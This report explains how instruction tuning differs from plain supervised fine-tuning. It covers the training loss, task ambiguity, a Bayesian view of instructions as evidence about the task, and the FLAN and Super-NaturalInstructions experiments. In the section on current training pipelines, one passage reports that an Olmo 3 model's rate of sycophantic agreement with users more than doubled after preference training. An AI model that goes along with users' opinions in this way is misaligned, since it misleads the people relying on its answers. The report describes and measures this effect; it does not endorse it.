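# Instruction tuning and plain supervised fine-tuning: how explicit instructions reduce ambiguity for language models

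## What the two methods are, and what an ambiguous input is

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model further on example inputs, each paired with the output its developers want. Instruction tuning is SFT on many tasks at once, where every input also includes an instruction in ordinary language. Models follow instructions much better after this training. But they also get more examples, a wider range of tasks, and practice answering in the expected format, so the improvement alone doesn't show how much the instructions contribute, or why.

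### Next-token prediction and the SFT loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of document, but it may not do what someone asks. Given a quiz question, it may answer it or add a second quiz question, since both are common on web pages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI started from this mismatch between the training objective and the user's purpose in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

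SFT keeps the same kind of prediction and changes the data. Write x for the input and y for the wanted output, which has T tokens. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to lower this loss:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, averaged over the output tokens. If an output has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is about 0.34. A model that gave every right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. In an example from the textbook *The Craft of Post-Training*, the loss drops from 2.3 to 1.8, which means the typical probability of the right token rises from about 10% to about 17%.

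The sum runs over the output only. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, note that their model "is never trained to generate the input". An instruction is part of x, so under this loss the model isn't trained to produce it. The instruction can affect training only by changing the information the model uses to predict y.

### One training example in three forms

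A translation example from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference. The researchers trained a model named FLAN at Google and wanted to know whether its written instructions mattered.

| Form of the input | Input | Wanted output |
|---|---|---|
| Bare sentence | The dog runs. | Le chien court. |
| Dataset name added | [Translation: WMT'14 to French] The dog runs. | Le chien court. |
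| Written instruction added | Please translate this sentence to French: "The dog runs." | Le chien court. |

All three rows have the same output and loss formula. A person who received only the bare sentence could not tell whether to translate it, correct it or continue the story. During training, the French output shows that the task is translation, but no output is available when the model is used. When Wei and colleagues tested the model they had trained on bare inputs, they had to include the written instructions because otherwise "the model would not know what task to perform".

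The dataset name is an intermediate case. WMT'14 is a standard collection of translation data from 2014, and the tag identifies both the task and the language, though in a researcher's shorthand. Comparing the first row with the third therefore tests the value of having any statement of the task at all. Comparing the second with the third comes closer to testing the value of ordinary language. (Both of the reduced forms did substantially worse than FLAN on new kinds of task.)

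### Two names for one stage

Instruction tuning is a kind of SFT, and many writers now use the two names for the same stage. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, defines SFT as training that aims to teach models to follow human instructions and to answer in the desired format and style. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, uses "supervised instruction tuning" as a single term. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) cites the FLAN paper for the "classic" SFT objective, although FLAN's novelty was in its inputs, not its objective.

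On this usage, it makes little sense to ask whether instruction tuning beats SFT. The testable comparison is between two runs of the same training method, one with an informative instruction in the input and one without. Below, "plain SFT" means SFT whose inputs contain either no instruction or the same fixed one throughout. Training with a fixed line such as "Complete the following task" counts as plain SFT because the line is the same for a translation and a film review, so it can't help the model tell them apart.

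Plain SFT can make the task clear without an instruction. If every training example is a translation from English to French, the model needs only the English sentence, because training has already fixed the task. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, write this as M(x) = y, where M is the model, x is the input and y is the output. They contrast it with M(I, x) = y, where I is the task instruction and the model has had no training examples of that task. Without I, the model may have no indication of which task to do.

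### Two kinds of ambiguity

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, define task ambiguity as arising when more than one task is consistent with the instructions or labelled examples provided. Suppose a prompt contains one demonstration (a worked example of an input with its output) in which the sentence "The duck is in the canyon" is labelled X. The label might mean that the sentence mentions an animal or that it mentions an outdoor place, and the two readings give different answers for a new sentence about a duck in a museum. An instruction to output X whenever there is an animal would resolve the ambiguity, and so would another demonstration with a duck indoors. Tamkin and colleagues built a test named AmbiBench from sentences like these.

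A training set can also contain this ambiguity. Tamkin and colleagues, who trace the term to a 2018 paper by Finn and colleagues, include the case of an image classifier whose training pictures can all be sorted by a watermark. The pictures fit "recognise the object" and "find the watermark" equally well, and the developer may discover only later which task the system has learned.

A different problem arises when the task is clear and the material is not. Tamkin and colleagues give the example of deciding whom "her" refers to in the sentence "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". The sentence does not contain the answer, and a clearer instruction would not supply it. At most, an instruction could tell the model how to handle unsettled cases, such as by replying that the sentence leaves the matter open. Tamkin and colleagues use "ambiguous inputs" only for this second kind of ambiguity.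 In this report, "input ambiguity" means the first kind, task ambiguity, because an instruction can be expected to remove it.

### Explicit instructions and unstated intentions

A request is underspecified when it leaves out something needed to pick the wanted output, as most requests do even when the task is clear. Someone who asks for a summary of a report has named the task, but may not have mentioned the length or the intended reader, and has almost certainly not said that the summary should contain no invented facts. Ouyang and colleagues distinguish explicit intentions, such as following the instruction, from implicit ones, such as staying truthful and avoiding biased or harmful text. They wanted their model, InstructGPT, to act on both.

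The two methods are hard to separate in practice, as the data collected by Ouyang and colleagues shows. Most of their prompts stated the task directly ("Write a story about a wise frog"), but others conveyed it through a couple of sample frog stories, or through the opening of one for the model to continue. So not every input in this well-known instruction dataset contains an instruction. About 40 contractors wrote or ranked the answers. They were asked to infer what the user wanted, including anything left unstated, and to skip any prompt whose task was very unclear, which presumably removed many of the most ambiguous cases. The contractors were not the users, and the researchers acknowledge that a contractor could read a prompt differently from how its writer meant it.

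An instruction can convey only what somebody wrote down. If a model also behaves well on matters the request leaves out, it must have learned to do so from something else, such as the example answers. Evidence that models follow explicit instructions therefore does not show that they fill in what a user leaves unsaid.

### Where instruction tuning came from

The method took shape in about a year. In April 2021, Mishra and colleagues released Natural Instructions, which took the guidelines researchers had written for the crowdworkers who produced nine language datasets and divided them into 61 tasks with 193,000 examples. Wei and colleagues followed in September with FLAN, using the name "instruction tuning". They took 62 existing datasets and wrote ten templates for each, mostly different wordings of the task. Sanh and colleagues released T0 in October, drawing on an open collection of 2,073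 prompts by 36 contributors. InstructGPT, in March 2022, moved away from academic datasets. Its SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts, some by contractors and some from OpenAI's customers, and was followed by training on human rankings of answers. Ouyang and colleagues estimated that classification and question answering, the main tasks in the earlier collections, accounted for only about 18% of customers' use of the models.

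The three projects of 2021 judged success by held-out tasks, meaning kinds of task that the researchers kept out of fine-tuning and used only for testing. How strict this is depends on what counts as a kind. For FLAN, Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if training included no dataset from any of its task groups, so they had to train a separate model for each group they tested. In the main split of Natural Instructions, two tasks from each category went into the test set and the rest stayed in training, so a held-out question-writing task could have eleven related tasks in training. Mishra and colleagues also ran stricter splits that held out a whole category. For T0, the researchers held out four whole tasks and conceded that the boundaries between tasks are fuzzy.

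FLAN and T0 were tested mainly zero-shot, that is, with no demonstrations in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt can still include an instruction, which is often the only thing that identifies the task. The instructions in Natural Instructions, however, contain 4.9 positive examples on average, so a model that improves with them may be drawing on the examples as well as on the task description.

None of this explained why the wording helped. The leading hypothesis in 2021 was that models learn to understand prompts as task instructions, but other researchers had already questioned whether a prompt's meaning mattered much. Sanh and colleagues chose to "remain agnostic" and claimed only that prompts are a natural format for training on many tasks, and that in practice this training carries over to new tasks.

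### Its place in current training

Instruction tuning is now an early stage in a longer process. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the standard recipe is SFT, then reinforcement learning, then on-policy distillation. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and is updated based on their scores, which may come from a program that checks the result or from a second model that predicts human preferences. In on-policy distillation, the model also generates the answers, but it is corrected at every token using a teacher model's probabilities. NVIDIA's pipeline in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also starts with a general SFT stage. For its V4 series, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models, each with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

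Many pipelines include preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. In the openly documented models Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, it comes directly after SFT and before reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). But NVIDIA combined human-preference scores and automatic checks in one reinforcement learning stage for its newer Nemotron 3.5 models, and builders of reasoning and agent models often leave preference training out, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, points out. SFT is harder to drop because, as the guide explains, reinforcement learning reshapes attempts that a model already makes and "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes".

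SFT data have changed a good deal since "The dog runs." For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA had other companies' models generate the solutions to its mathematics and coding problems, and discarded reasoning responses shorter than 5,000 tokens. It also added 14,169 records of a model using tools to answer questions about videos. The target output in such a record can be a long series of actions, so the request at the top is only a small part of the example.

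Informative instructions are also used after SFT. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek began each reinforcement learning prompt with a line requesting a reasoning effort between 1 and 100, and penalised long reasoning more heavily when the requested effort was low. Each training question appeared at several effort levels, so only the number in that line indicated how much reasoning was wanted.

The later stages complicate any comparison between a base model and a finished assistant, because they can change behaviour a great deal by themselves. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* documents that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with the user's opinion) more than doubled after preference training, and that the increase persisted through reinforcement learning. To attribute a difference to the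 instructions, researchers need models that differ in little else.

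## The theory: an instruction as evidence about the task

Probability theory gives a way to predict when an instruction should help a model, and by how much. On this view, the instruction is evidence about which task the user has in mind, as are the input and any demonstrations in the prompt. The model's answer depends on how it weights that evidence.

### Weighing the possible tasks

The idea comes from work on demonstrations by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021). In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, they asked why a base model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without being trained to do so. Their answer starts with ordinary web pages, where a model has to infer what kind of page it is reading to predict the next word. Short biographies, for instance, tend to run from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Given the prompt "Albert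 Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", a model that has inferred the biography pattern continues with "Polish".

The same reasoning extends to instructions. Write t for a task, x for the input, z for the instruction and y for the output. The model's prediction is then a weighted sum over tasks:

p(y | x, z) = Σₜ p(t | x, z) p(y | x, t)

Here p(y | x, t) is the probability of output y for input x if the task were t, and p(t | x, z) is the weight on that task given the input and the instruction z. If the instruction and the input are independent once the task is fixed, then by Bayes' rule this weight is proportional to p(t | x) p(z | t). The first factor is how plausible the task is from the input alone, and the second is how often such an instruction accompanies that task.

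Suppose a bare English sentence is equally likely to call for a French translation or a grammar correction, and the word "French" occurs in 60% of translation prompts and 1% of correction prompts. Seeing the word raises the probability of translation from 0.5 to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.01), or about 0.98. Any word that occurs much more often with one task than with the others is strong evidence for that task, even if it doesn't define it.

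The formula assumes that an instruction affects the output only by identifying the task, so tasks have to be defined narrowly. For example, "translate politely" and "translate casually" count as separate tasks.

A trained model should behave roughly like this because the average log-loss of any predictor equals the loss of the weighted sum plus a penalty for departing from it (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026, *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*). Training that reached the minimum loss would therefore arrive at the weighted sum, though real training stops short of that minimum. The result covers only prompts that can occur in the training data. A prompt with zero probability contributes nothing to the average, so a model can do anything on it without raising the loss.

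Demonstrations enter the same calculation, and each new one multiplies in another factor. Xie and colleagues proved that the weight on every wrong task shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate, provided that the examples separate the right task from its rivals by more than the error that comes from the prompt's unnatural format. They assumed a model that fits its pretraining data exactly, and documents that come from a simple random generator (a hidden Markov model). Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, give a more recent result for a mixture of regression problems. They split the error into a part due to imperfect training and a part due to real uncertainty about the task. Uncertainty about which type of problem it is vanishes exponentially fast with the number of examples, and what remains is the difficulty of the problem itself. So a few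 demonstrations should be able to replace an instruction that only names the type of task. Their bound on the training error is for a simplified transformer that averages its examples with equal weight. (The transformer is the network design behind current language models.)

### Ambiguity in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, written H. With n equally likely outputs, the entropy is log₂ n bits, so each bit is one yes-or-no question still to be settled. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about the output when only the input is known, and H(Y|X,Z) is what remains once the instruction is known too. The difference is the ambiguity that the instruction removes, and its standard name is conditional mutual information:

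I(Y;Z|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z)

Take the sentence "The dog runs." again, with four equally likely tasks: translate it into French, translate it into German, put it in the past tense, or turn it into a question.

| Instruction | Outputs still possible | Ambiguity left | Best chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Le chien court. / Der Hund rennt. / The dog ran. / Does the dog run? | 2 bits | 1 in 4 |
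| "Translate" | Le chien court. / Der Hund rennt. | 1 bit | 1 in 2 |
| "Translate into French" | Le chien court. | 0 bits | Certain |

If the loss is summed over the whole output, H(Y|X) is the lowest average loss that any model could reach on bare inputs, and H(Y|X,Z) is the lowest it could reach with instructions. Their difference, I(Y;Z|X), is therefore the most that reading the instruction can take off the loss. The SFT loss uses natural logarithms, so 2 bits come to about 1.39.

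That saving can look tiny when the loss is averaged over a long output. In the example, the four outputs begin with different words, so the instruction saves all 2 bits on the first word. After "Le", the model can predict the rest without the instruction. If the output had 200 tokens, the same 2 bits would lower the average loss by only about 0.007 nats per token, even though they decide whether the answer is right or entirely wrong. A small gap in loss between two training runs is therefore poor evidence that the instructions did little.

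*What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) proposes a practical measure related to this one. For each token of a training answer, it compares the surprisal (the negative logarithm of the token's probability) with and without the task input, and computes the share that the input explains. If the input raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.8, the surprisal falls from 3.3 bits to 0.3, so the input explains about 90% of it. The comparison removes the whole input, but one could remove only the instruction instead.

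I(Y;Z|X) measures the reduction in uncertainty about the output, not about the task. In an example from Tong and colleagues, the pairs Japan–Tokyo and France–Paris fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city". For either country, an instruction that specifies the task removes no ambiguity about the output, because both tasks give the same answer. For the United States, it removes one bit, because the answer could be Washington or New York.

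Demonstrations can be ambiguous too. To test how much this matters, the researchers asked two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 model to name the sport that goes with a country, after seeing examples that fit either one rule or several. With eight examples, the larger model was right 60% of the time after the unambiguous examples and 20% after the ambiguous ones. It had scored 27% with only two ambiguous examples, so adding more didn't help. The two sets contained different countries and sports, so they may have differed in ways other than ambiguity.

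Some uncertainty, H(Y|X,Z), remains however good the instruction is. Many different stories would satisfy a request for a story about a wise frog, and no instruction determines whose phone the nurse handed over.

### When an instruction is worth nothing

Suppose every English sentence in a training set is paired with a French translation, every arithmetic problem with a number and every film review with a rating. The form of the input then identifies the task, so H(Y|X) equals H(Y|X,Z) and the instruction adds zero bits of information about the output. A model tuned on bare inputs can do as well on these tasks as one tuned with instructions (the next section reports such equal scores). But it should do worse on a new task whose inputs look like the old ones. For example, when given an English sentence to simplify, it may well produce French.

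I(Y;Z|X) is also zero if the instruction never varies, as with the fixed line in some plain SFT. Training then does not reward the model for using the instruction. Paraphrases assigned at random across all the tasks don't fix this, because they add no information about the output. The instruction has to vary in a way that helps predict the output beyond what the input already reveals. The surest way to achieve this is to show the same input under different instructions, with a different answer each time. DeepSeek's effort line, described above, comes close to this.

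This claim is about what training rewards, which may not match how a model behaves. Most base models already respond to some instructions because of their pretraining. Tuning with one fixed instruction might preserve or weaken that ability, and the loss is the same in both cases because the data contains no other instructions. Only an experiment can show which happens, such as the one with the puzzle game Sokoban under "Fine-tuning with one fixed instruction or with many".

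### What a description is worth in demonstrations

Bits are exact but hard to relate to practice. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) instead count how many demonstrations would lower the error as much as the description does. They call this number the effective sample size (ESS), a term from Bayesian statistics. If two demonstrations plus a description give the same error as twelve demonstrations alone, the description has an ESS of 10.

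To calculate this exactly, they used linear regression. A task is a list of d hidden weights. Each demonstration shows d random inputs and an output, which is the weighted sum of the inputs plus some noise, and the model has to predict the output for new inputs. A description supplies a guess at the weights. It has two properties:

- Its specificity, c, is 1/τ², where τ is the typical distance between each guessed weight and the true one. A description with τ = 0.1 has c = 100.
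- Its reliability, p, is the probability that it is about the right task at all. If it isn't, the guess is unrelated to the true weights.

In one illustration, "Write this report as an accountant" has low specificity and a step-by-step workflow has high specificity. An instruction is less reliable if, for example, it is outdated or was meant for another job.

Take a fully reliable description first. With no demonstrations, the error is the uncertainty left in d weights, which is dτ², or d/c. A predictor without the description, and with almost no idea of the weights beforehand, has an error of d/(t − d − 1) after t demonstrations. The two errors match when

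t = c + d + 1

At c = 100 and d = 5, the description is worth about 106 demonstrations. The c term arises because each demonstration adds one unit of precision on average. The extra d + 1 arises because random inputs cover some directions worse than others, so a predictor needs a few more demonstrations to fill the gaps. This extra shrinks toward zero as demonstrations accumulate. After 100 demonstrations, the description is worth another 103.

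A description is worth much less when it leaves something out. One that specifies three of the five weights with the same precision, and leaves the other two open, is worth only 3.2 demonstrations at the start. Nearly all the error now comes from the two open weights, and more detail about the other three cannot reduce it. After 100 demonstrations have supplied the missing information, the same description is worth 44. This partial description is probably the theory's closest match to an ordinary underspecified request.

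Doubt about relevance does similar damage. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the description belongs to another task. With no demonstrations, nothing in the prompt shows whether it does, so the best a predictor can do is follow the description at 90% strength. The expected error is then

[(1 − p²)τ₀² + p²τ²] d

where τ₀² is the variance of the weights when there is no description. Nguyen and colleagues set it to 10. The error without any information is 50. With a perfectly reliable description at c = 100 it is 0.05, and at p = 0.9 it is about 9.5. Almost all of that 9.5 comes from the unlucky one case in ten, where extra detail is useless because it is detail about the wrong task. Between four and five demonstrations bring the error down to the same level, which is why the description's value has a ceiling of about 4.7 demonstrations, however specific it is. Raising c from 1 to 100 multiplies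 the value of a reliable description by about eighteen. For the unreliable one it goes from 4.1 to 4.7.

Demonstrations raise the limit on how much an unreliable description can be worth, because they show whether it fits the task. After 100 demonstrations, the unreliable description is worth 83.5 more. A vague but fully reliable description (c of about 0.52) is also worth 4.7 without demonstrations, but after 100 it is worth only 0.45. An instruction that may be wrong and an instruction that says little can therefore look equally useful when tested zero-shot, though demonstrations would make only the one that may be wrong much more useful.

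### Do models use descriptions this well?

Nguyen and colleagues first trained small transformers from scratch on these regression problems. Half of the training prompts included a description. It contained only the guess, so the networks had to learn during training how precise and how reliable such guesses were. When test conditions matched training, the networks came close to the ideal value. The largest shortfall was at c = 10 and full reliability, where the value was 14.3 demonstrations instead of the ideal 16.1.

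The networks also relied on descriptions in testing about as much as they had learned to in training. Those trained with 10% irrelevant descriptions still gave descriptions too little weight when every one in the test was relevant, and got only 60% of the possible value from them. The reverse mistake did little harm at first, but networks trained on perfectly reliable descriptions kept relying on them when demonstrations contradicted them. From six demonstrations onward, descriptions on average made these networks' predictions worse than having none. Including just 1% irrelevant descriptions in training was enough to prevent this. A small share of mismatched instructions in instruction-tuning data might likewise make a model better at detecting a bad one, though a 9.5-million-parameter regression network is weak evidence for that.

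For pretrained language models, the researchers switched to a simpler problem. The prompt lists a few numbers scattered around a hidden mean and asks for the next one, and a description gives a likely value for the mean, with a standard deviation. Suppose the description gives 510 with a standard deviation of 30. The numbers themselves have a standard deviation of 60, and the two shown are 548 and 431. The description is then as informative about the mean as (60/30)² = 4 numbers, so the best prediction is the weighted average (4 × 510 + 2 × 489.5)/6, or about 503. The table shows results for a much more specific description, equivalent to 36 numbers, from models that answered at once and models that wrote out their reasoning first.

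| Predictor | Reliable, no reasoning | Reliable, reasoning | 10% chance of being wrong, no reasoning | 10% chance of being wrong, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian ideal | 34.6 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 28 | not tested | 3.2 |

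The values in the table are median effective sample sizes over prompts with one, two and four numbers. None of the five models tested without reasoning got even a third of the description's value, although the prompt stated everything they needed. With reasoning, three of the four models in the table were as good as ideal. The table leaves out two smaller models because their results don't fit the scale. Qwen3.5 9B predicted almost ideally with reasoning, but its error without a description stopped falling too early for a comparison, and gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic mistakes.

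A specific description also contains a better guess, so a model could score well by copying the guess and ignoring the stated precision. To check for this, the researchers kept the accurate guesses but described them as much less precise. This lowered the ideal value to 13.7, and the three best models' values fell to between 11 and 14, so they were using the stated precision.

The results in the right-hand columns of the table depend on a sentence in the prompt saying that, if the description was wrong, the mean could be any whole number from 100 to 999. When the prompt gave a 50% chance of error and said only that the mean was otherwise "unknown", GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning, came close to the ideal answer in 10% of its replies. When the prompt gave the range, that rose to 90%. For Opus 4.6, the share rose from 15% to 98%. Some of the models' apparent failure to update was therefore due to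 missing information in the prompt. The ideal answer also depends on what "unknown" means, so the researchers had to assume a meaning to calculate it.

### Instructions never paired with the task

The argument so far assumes that the model has learned something about which instructions go with which tasks. Tong and colleagues studied what happens when it has not. They call an instruction supported if the pretraining data ever paired it with the intended task, so that p(z | t) is above zero, and unsupported otherwise. In Indian English, for example, "please revert with the numbers" asks for a reply, but a model trained on text where "revert" appears mainly in programming may associate it with undoing a change. If that text never paired the instruction with drafting a reply, the instruction is unsupported for that task, even though its words are common.

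For supported instructions, they prove that the error after N demonstrations is at most

βe^(−αN) + ε

where α measures how well each demonstration separates the right task from its closest rival, ε is the gap between the real model and the Bayesian ideal, and β collects everything that doesn't grow with N, including the effect of a single instruction. A good instruction gives the model a head start, and the demonstrations determine how fast it improves from there.

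Under Bayes' rule, an unsupported instruction sets the weight on the right task to zero, and no number of demonstrations can raise it. A real model still returns an answer, so Tong and colleagues replace the zero with a positive value by extending the model's scores smoothly from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one. An unsupported instruction used consistently then lowers the right task's odds by a fixed factor, which demonstrations can outweigh. If "revert" makes the wrong task a thousand times likelier, and each demonstration favours the right task by a factor of ten, three demonstrations cancel the error. But if each demonstration comes with a new misleading instruction, the misleading effects accumulate as fast as the evidence, and improvement is not guaranteed.

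The extension is the weak point of the argument. The researchers acknowledge that the training data don't determine it and that a smooth extension may be wrong. They did find some smoothness in a real model, a small Qwen3. When they gradually moved the model's internal representation of "Perform addition modulo 17" toward that of "Perform subtraction modulo 17", its answers changed little at first and then sharply around the middle.

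They also tested both kinds of mismatch on the larger Qwen3 model, with up to 50 addition examples. When every example had a multiplication sign but gave the sum, the model's confidence in the right answer started low and recovered as examples accumulated. When the sign changed at random between multiplication, division and subtraction, confidence stayed low and erratic. These results agree with the theory, but the test used a single problem with a fixed answer, and nobody outside Alibaba can check how often the model's training data paired a multiplication sign with a sum.

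In the theory, repeating an instruction adds no evidence about the task, but each independently written instruction may add some. The researchers trained small transformers on prompts that contained both copies and independent instructions, with demonstrations that fitted addition, subtraction and multiplication equally well. The networks' answers shifted with the number of distinct instructions, but not detectably with the number of copies.

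In these terms, instruction tuning adds supported pairings by showing the model which wordings go with which tasks. That alone would not explain success on a task that is new in every respect. A task missing from the model's repertoire has zero weight, and neither instructions nor demonstrations can change that. Tong and colleagues suggest breaking such a task into familiar steps. They trained small networks on three operations (add 1, double, subtract 3, all modulo 17) and tested them on the combination, 2x − 1, which the networks had never seen as a single task. The networks were wrong about 96% of the time when asked for it directly, even after 64 demonstrations, but less than 1% of the time when given the three steps as a plan. A plan of equal length that contained unfamiliar steps failed in about 90% of cases. The held-out tasks in the FLAN and T0 experiments may have been new only as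 combinations or relatives of things the models could already do, but the theory can't establish that for a real model.

### From regression to ordinary language

The figures of 106 and 4.7 come from one regression problem and do not apply to a request to summarise a report. Nobody knows the values of c and p for an English sentence, or what d would be. Relevance is also all or nothing in the model, whereas real instructions are often right about one thing and wrong about another.

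Nguyen and colleagues show that the ceiling holds for distributions of any shape, since an irrelevance probability of 1 − p leaves at least that fraction of the original squared error before any demonstrations. But the ceiling's height depends on the error measure, and squared error weights large misses heavily. If answers were simply right or wrong, a model that followed a very specific instruction with 90% reliability would be right at least 90% of the time. The instruction would then be worth as many demonstrations as the model would need to reach that accuracy without it, which could be a great many for a hard task.

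One experiment took a first step towards ordinary language by using instructions in words. Models sorted office messages into folders A and B by a hidden rule that used two of six properties, such as whether the message requested a payment. There were 60 possible rules. A broad note named one of the two properties, which left 20 rules. A specific note named both and settled one requirement, which left two.

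Without sorted examples, the broad note removes about 1.6 bits of uncertainty about the rule but none about the answer, because a quarter of the possible rules put any given message in folder A both before and after the note. Combined with two sorted messages, the broad note was worth 1.4 demonstrations to an ideal predictor, and the specific note was worth 11.4. With reasoning, Haiku 5.5 gained the equivalent of 9.9 demonstrations from the specific note, and GPT-6 Sol gained 9.5. So the Bayesian account can describe models quite well when the instruction is a sentence, at least when the prompt spells out a short list of possible tasks.

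Haiku 5.5 has more trouble with looser wording. In the number-guessing task, the researchers replaced the stated normal distribution with phrases such as "about 510, give or take 30". Even with reasoning, the model then often repeated the described value. In one case, it gave the description a weight of 0.72 when the ideal was 0.20. Such phrases don't specify a distribution, so the model wasn't strictly wrong, but people write "give or take" far more often than they state a standard deviation.

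*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives further evidence against treating language models as good Bayesians in general. In tests on probability puzzles and numerical inference, models generally violated Bayes' rule when they updated on new information in a prompt. They performed drastically better with reasoning and the ability to run code. The Bayesian account therefore better describes a model that works through a prompt step by step than one that answers immediately, as the FLAN and T0 models of 2021 did on most of their test questions.

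## Fine-tuning with and without instructions

The main experiments comparing fine-tuning on the same tasks with and without instructions date from 2021 to 2023 and used models much weaker than today's.

### FLAN without its instructions

Wei and colleagues started from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. They sorted their datasets into 12 clusters of related tasks, such as translation and reading comprehension. With no demonstrations in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3, an OpenAI base model with 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets. But FLAN had been fine-tuned on dozens of tasks and GPT-3 had not, so fine-tuning might explain the better results even without the instructions.

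To check, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning, once with only the sentence as input and once with a dataset name in front of it. They tested the models on four held-out clusters. In natural language inference, the model decides whether one statement follows from another. Closed-book questions come without a text that contains the answer. Most scores are percentages of correct answers, but the translation scores measure overlap with a reference translation.

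| Input in training | Input in the test | Inference | Reading comprehension | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Written instruction | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Dataset name | Dataset name | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Dataset name | Written instruction | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Bare input | Written instruction | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |

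Removing the instructions from training cost 17.9 points on average. The loss was 31 points on closed-book questions but only 6 on inference.

The untuned LaMDA-PT averages about 38.5 on the same four clusters, based on its scores on the separate datasets. So fine-tuning on dozens of tasks without instructions left the model's performance on new kinds of task roughly unchanged. This comparison is loose because the researchers gave the untuned model GPT-3-style prompts. It mostly failed with FLAN's instructions. Asked to translate "The dog runs." into French, for example, it wrote "The dog runs after the cat".

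The high inference score of the model trained with dataset names comes from one dataset of only 56 examples, where it got 83.9% and FLAN averaged 64.1%. On the other four inference datasets, the two models were level at about 54%. Dataset names therefore worked as well as instructions for inference, and the instructions' advantage came from the other three clusters.

Neither the variety of wordings nor the list of allowed answers in FLAN's prompts seems to be the main cause of the gap. FLAN was trained on up to ten wordings of each task, but in a separate experiment, using one, four or ten templates per dataset made almost no difference. FLAN's classification prompts also ended with a list of the allowed answers (the label space). The condition without instructions contained only inputs and outputs, so it presumably lacked this list too. That can't be the main explanation, though, because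 translation has no such list and its score still fell by half.

### How much of the gap is unfamiliar format

The model trained on bare inputs received no written instructions until the test. Its low score could mean that it had not learned to use instructions, or only that the prompts were unlike anything in its fine-tuning data.

The dataset-name condition partly answers this objection. The name-trained model scored 47.0 with names in the test and 46.6 with instructions, so the switch to an unfamiliar format cost it almost nothing on average. Even with names in both training and test, it stayed 8 points behind FLAN. A mismatch between training and test can't easily explain those 8 points. (The match was not perfect, since a model with no translation training had never seen a tag beginning "Translation".)

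The rest of the gap is harder to interpret. Both the name-trained and the bare-trained model were new to written instructions, yet the name-trained model did 9 points better with them. It may have learned to look outside the input for the task, whereas the bare-trained model could usually tell the task from the input. Or it may just have been used to seeing text before the input, so that an instruction was less disruptive. The FLAN experiment can't separate these explanations.

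A later study, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), tested the effect of format much more thoroughly. Its dataset has 1,616 tasks, each with a definition averaging about 57 words and a few worked examples. The researchers trained several copies of the 3-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google language model, on 757 English tasks, giving each copy the task information in a different form. They then tested every copy with every form on 119 tasks from categories absent from training. The scores are ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the words of an answer and their order match a reference answer.

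| Task information in training | Tested with a label | Tested with a definition | Tested with two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label (dataset and category) | 21.2 | 33.3 | 23.0 |
| Definition | 17.3 | 45.0 | 36.4 |
| Two examples | 12.7 | 22.4 | 49.3 |

Using definitions instead of labels in both training and test raised the score from 21.2 to 45.0. About half of that gain needed no training with definitions, since the model trained with labels scored 33.3 when given definitions in the test. The other half, from 33.3 to 45.0, came from training with definitions and combines familiarity with the format and skill at using the content.

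The bottom row shows how much an unfamiliar format can lower a model's score. The model trained with two examples was good at working out new tasks from examples, but it scored only 22.4 when given a definition. That is well below the label-trained model, even though a definition often describes a task more completely than two examples do. A poor score with an unfamiliar kind of prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned nothing about identifying tasks. Some of FLAN's 17.9-point gap may well come from the format, so the 8-point gain over dataset names is a safer estimate of the written instructions' effect.

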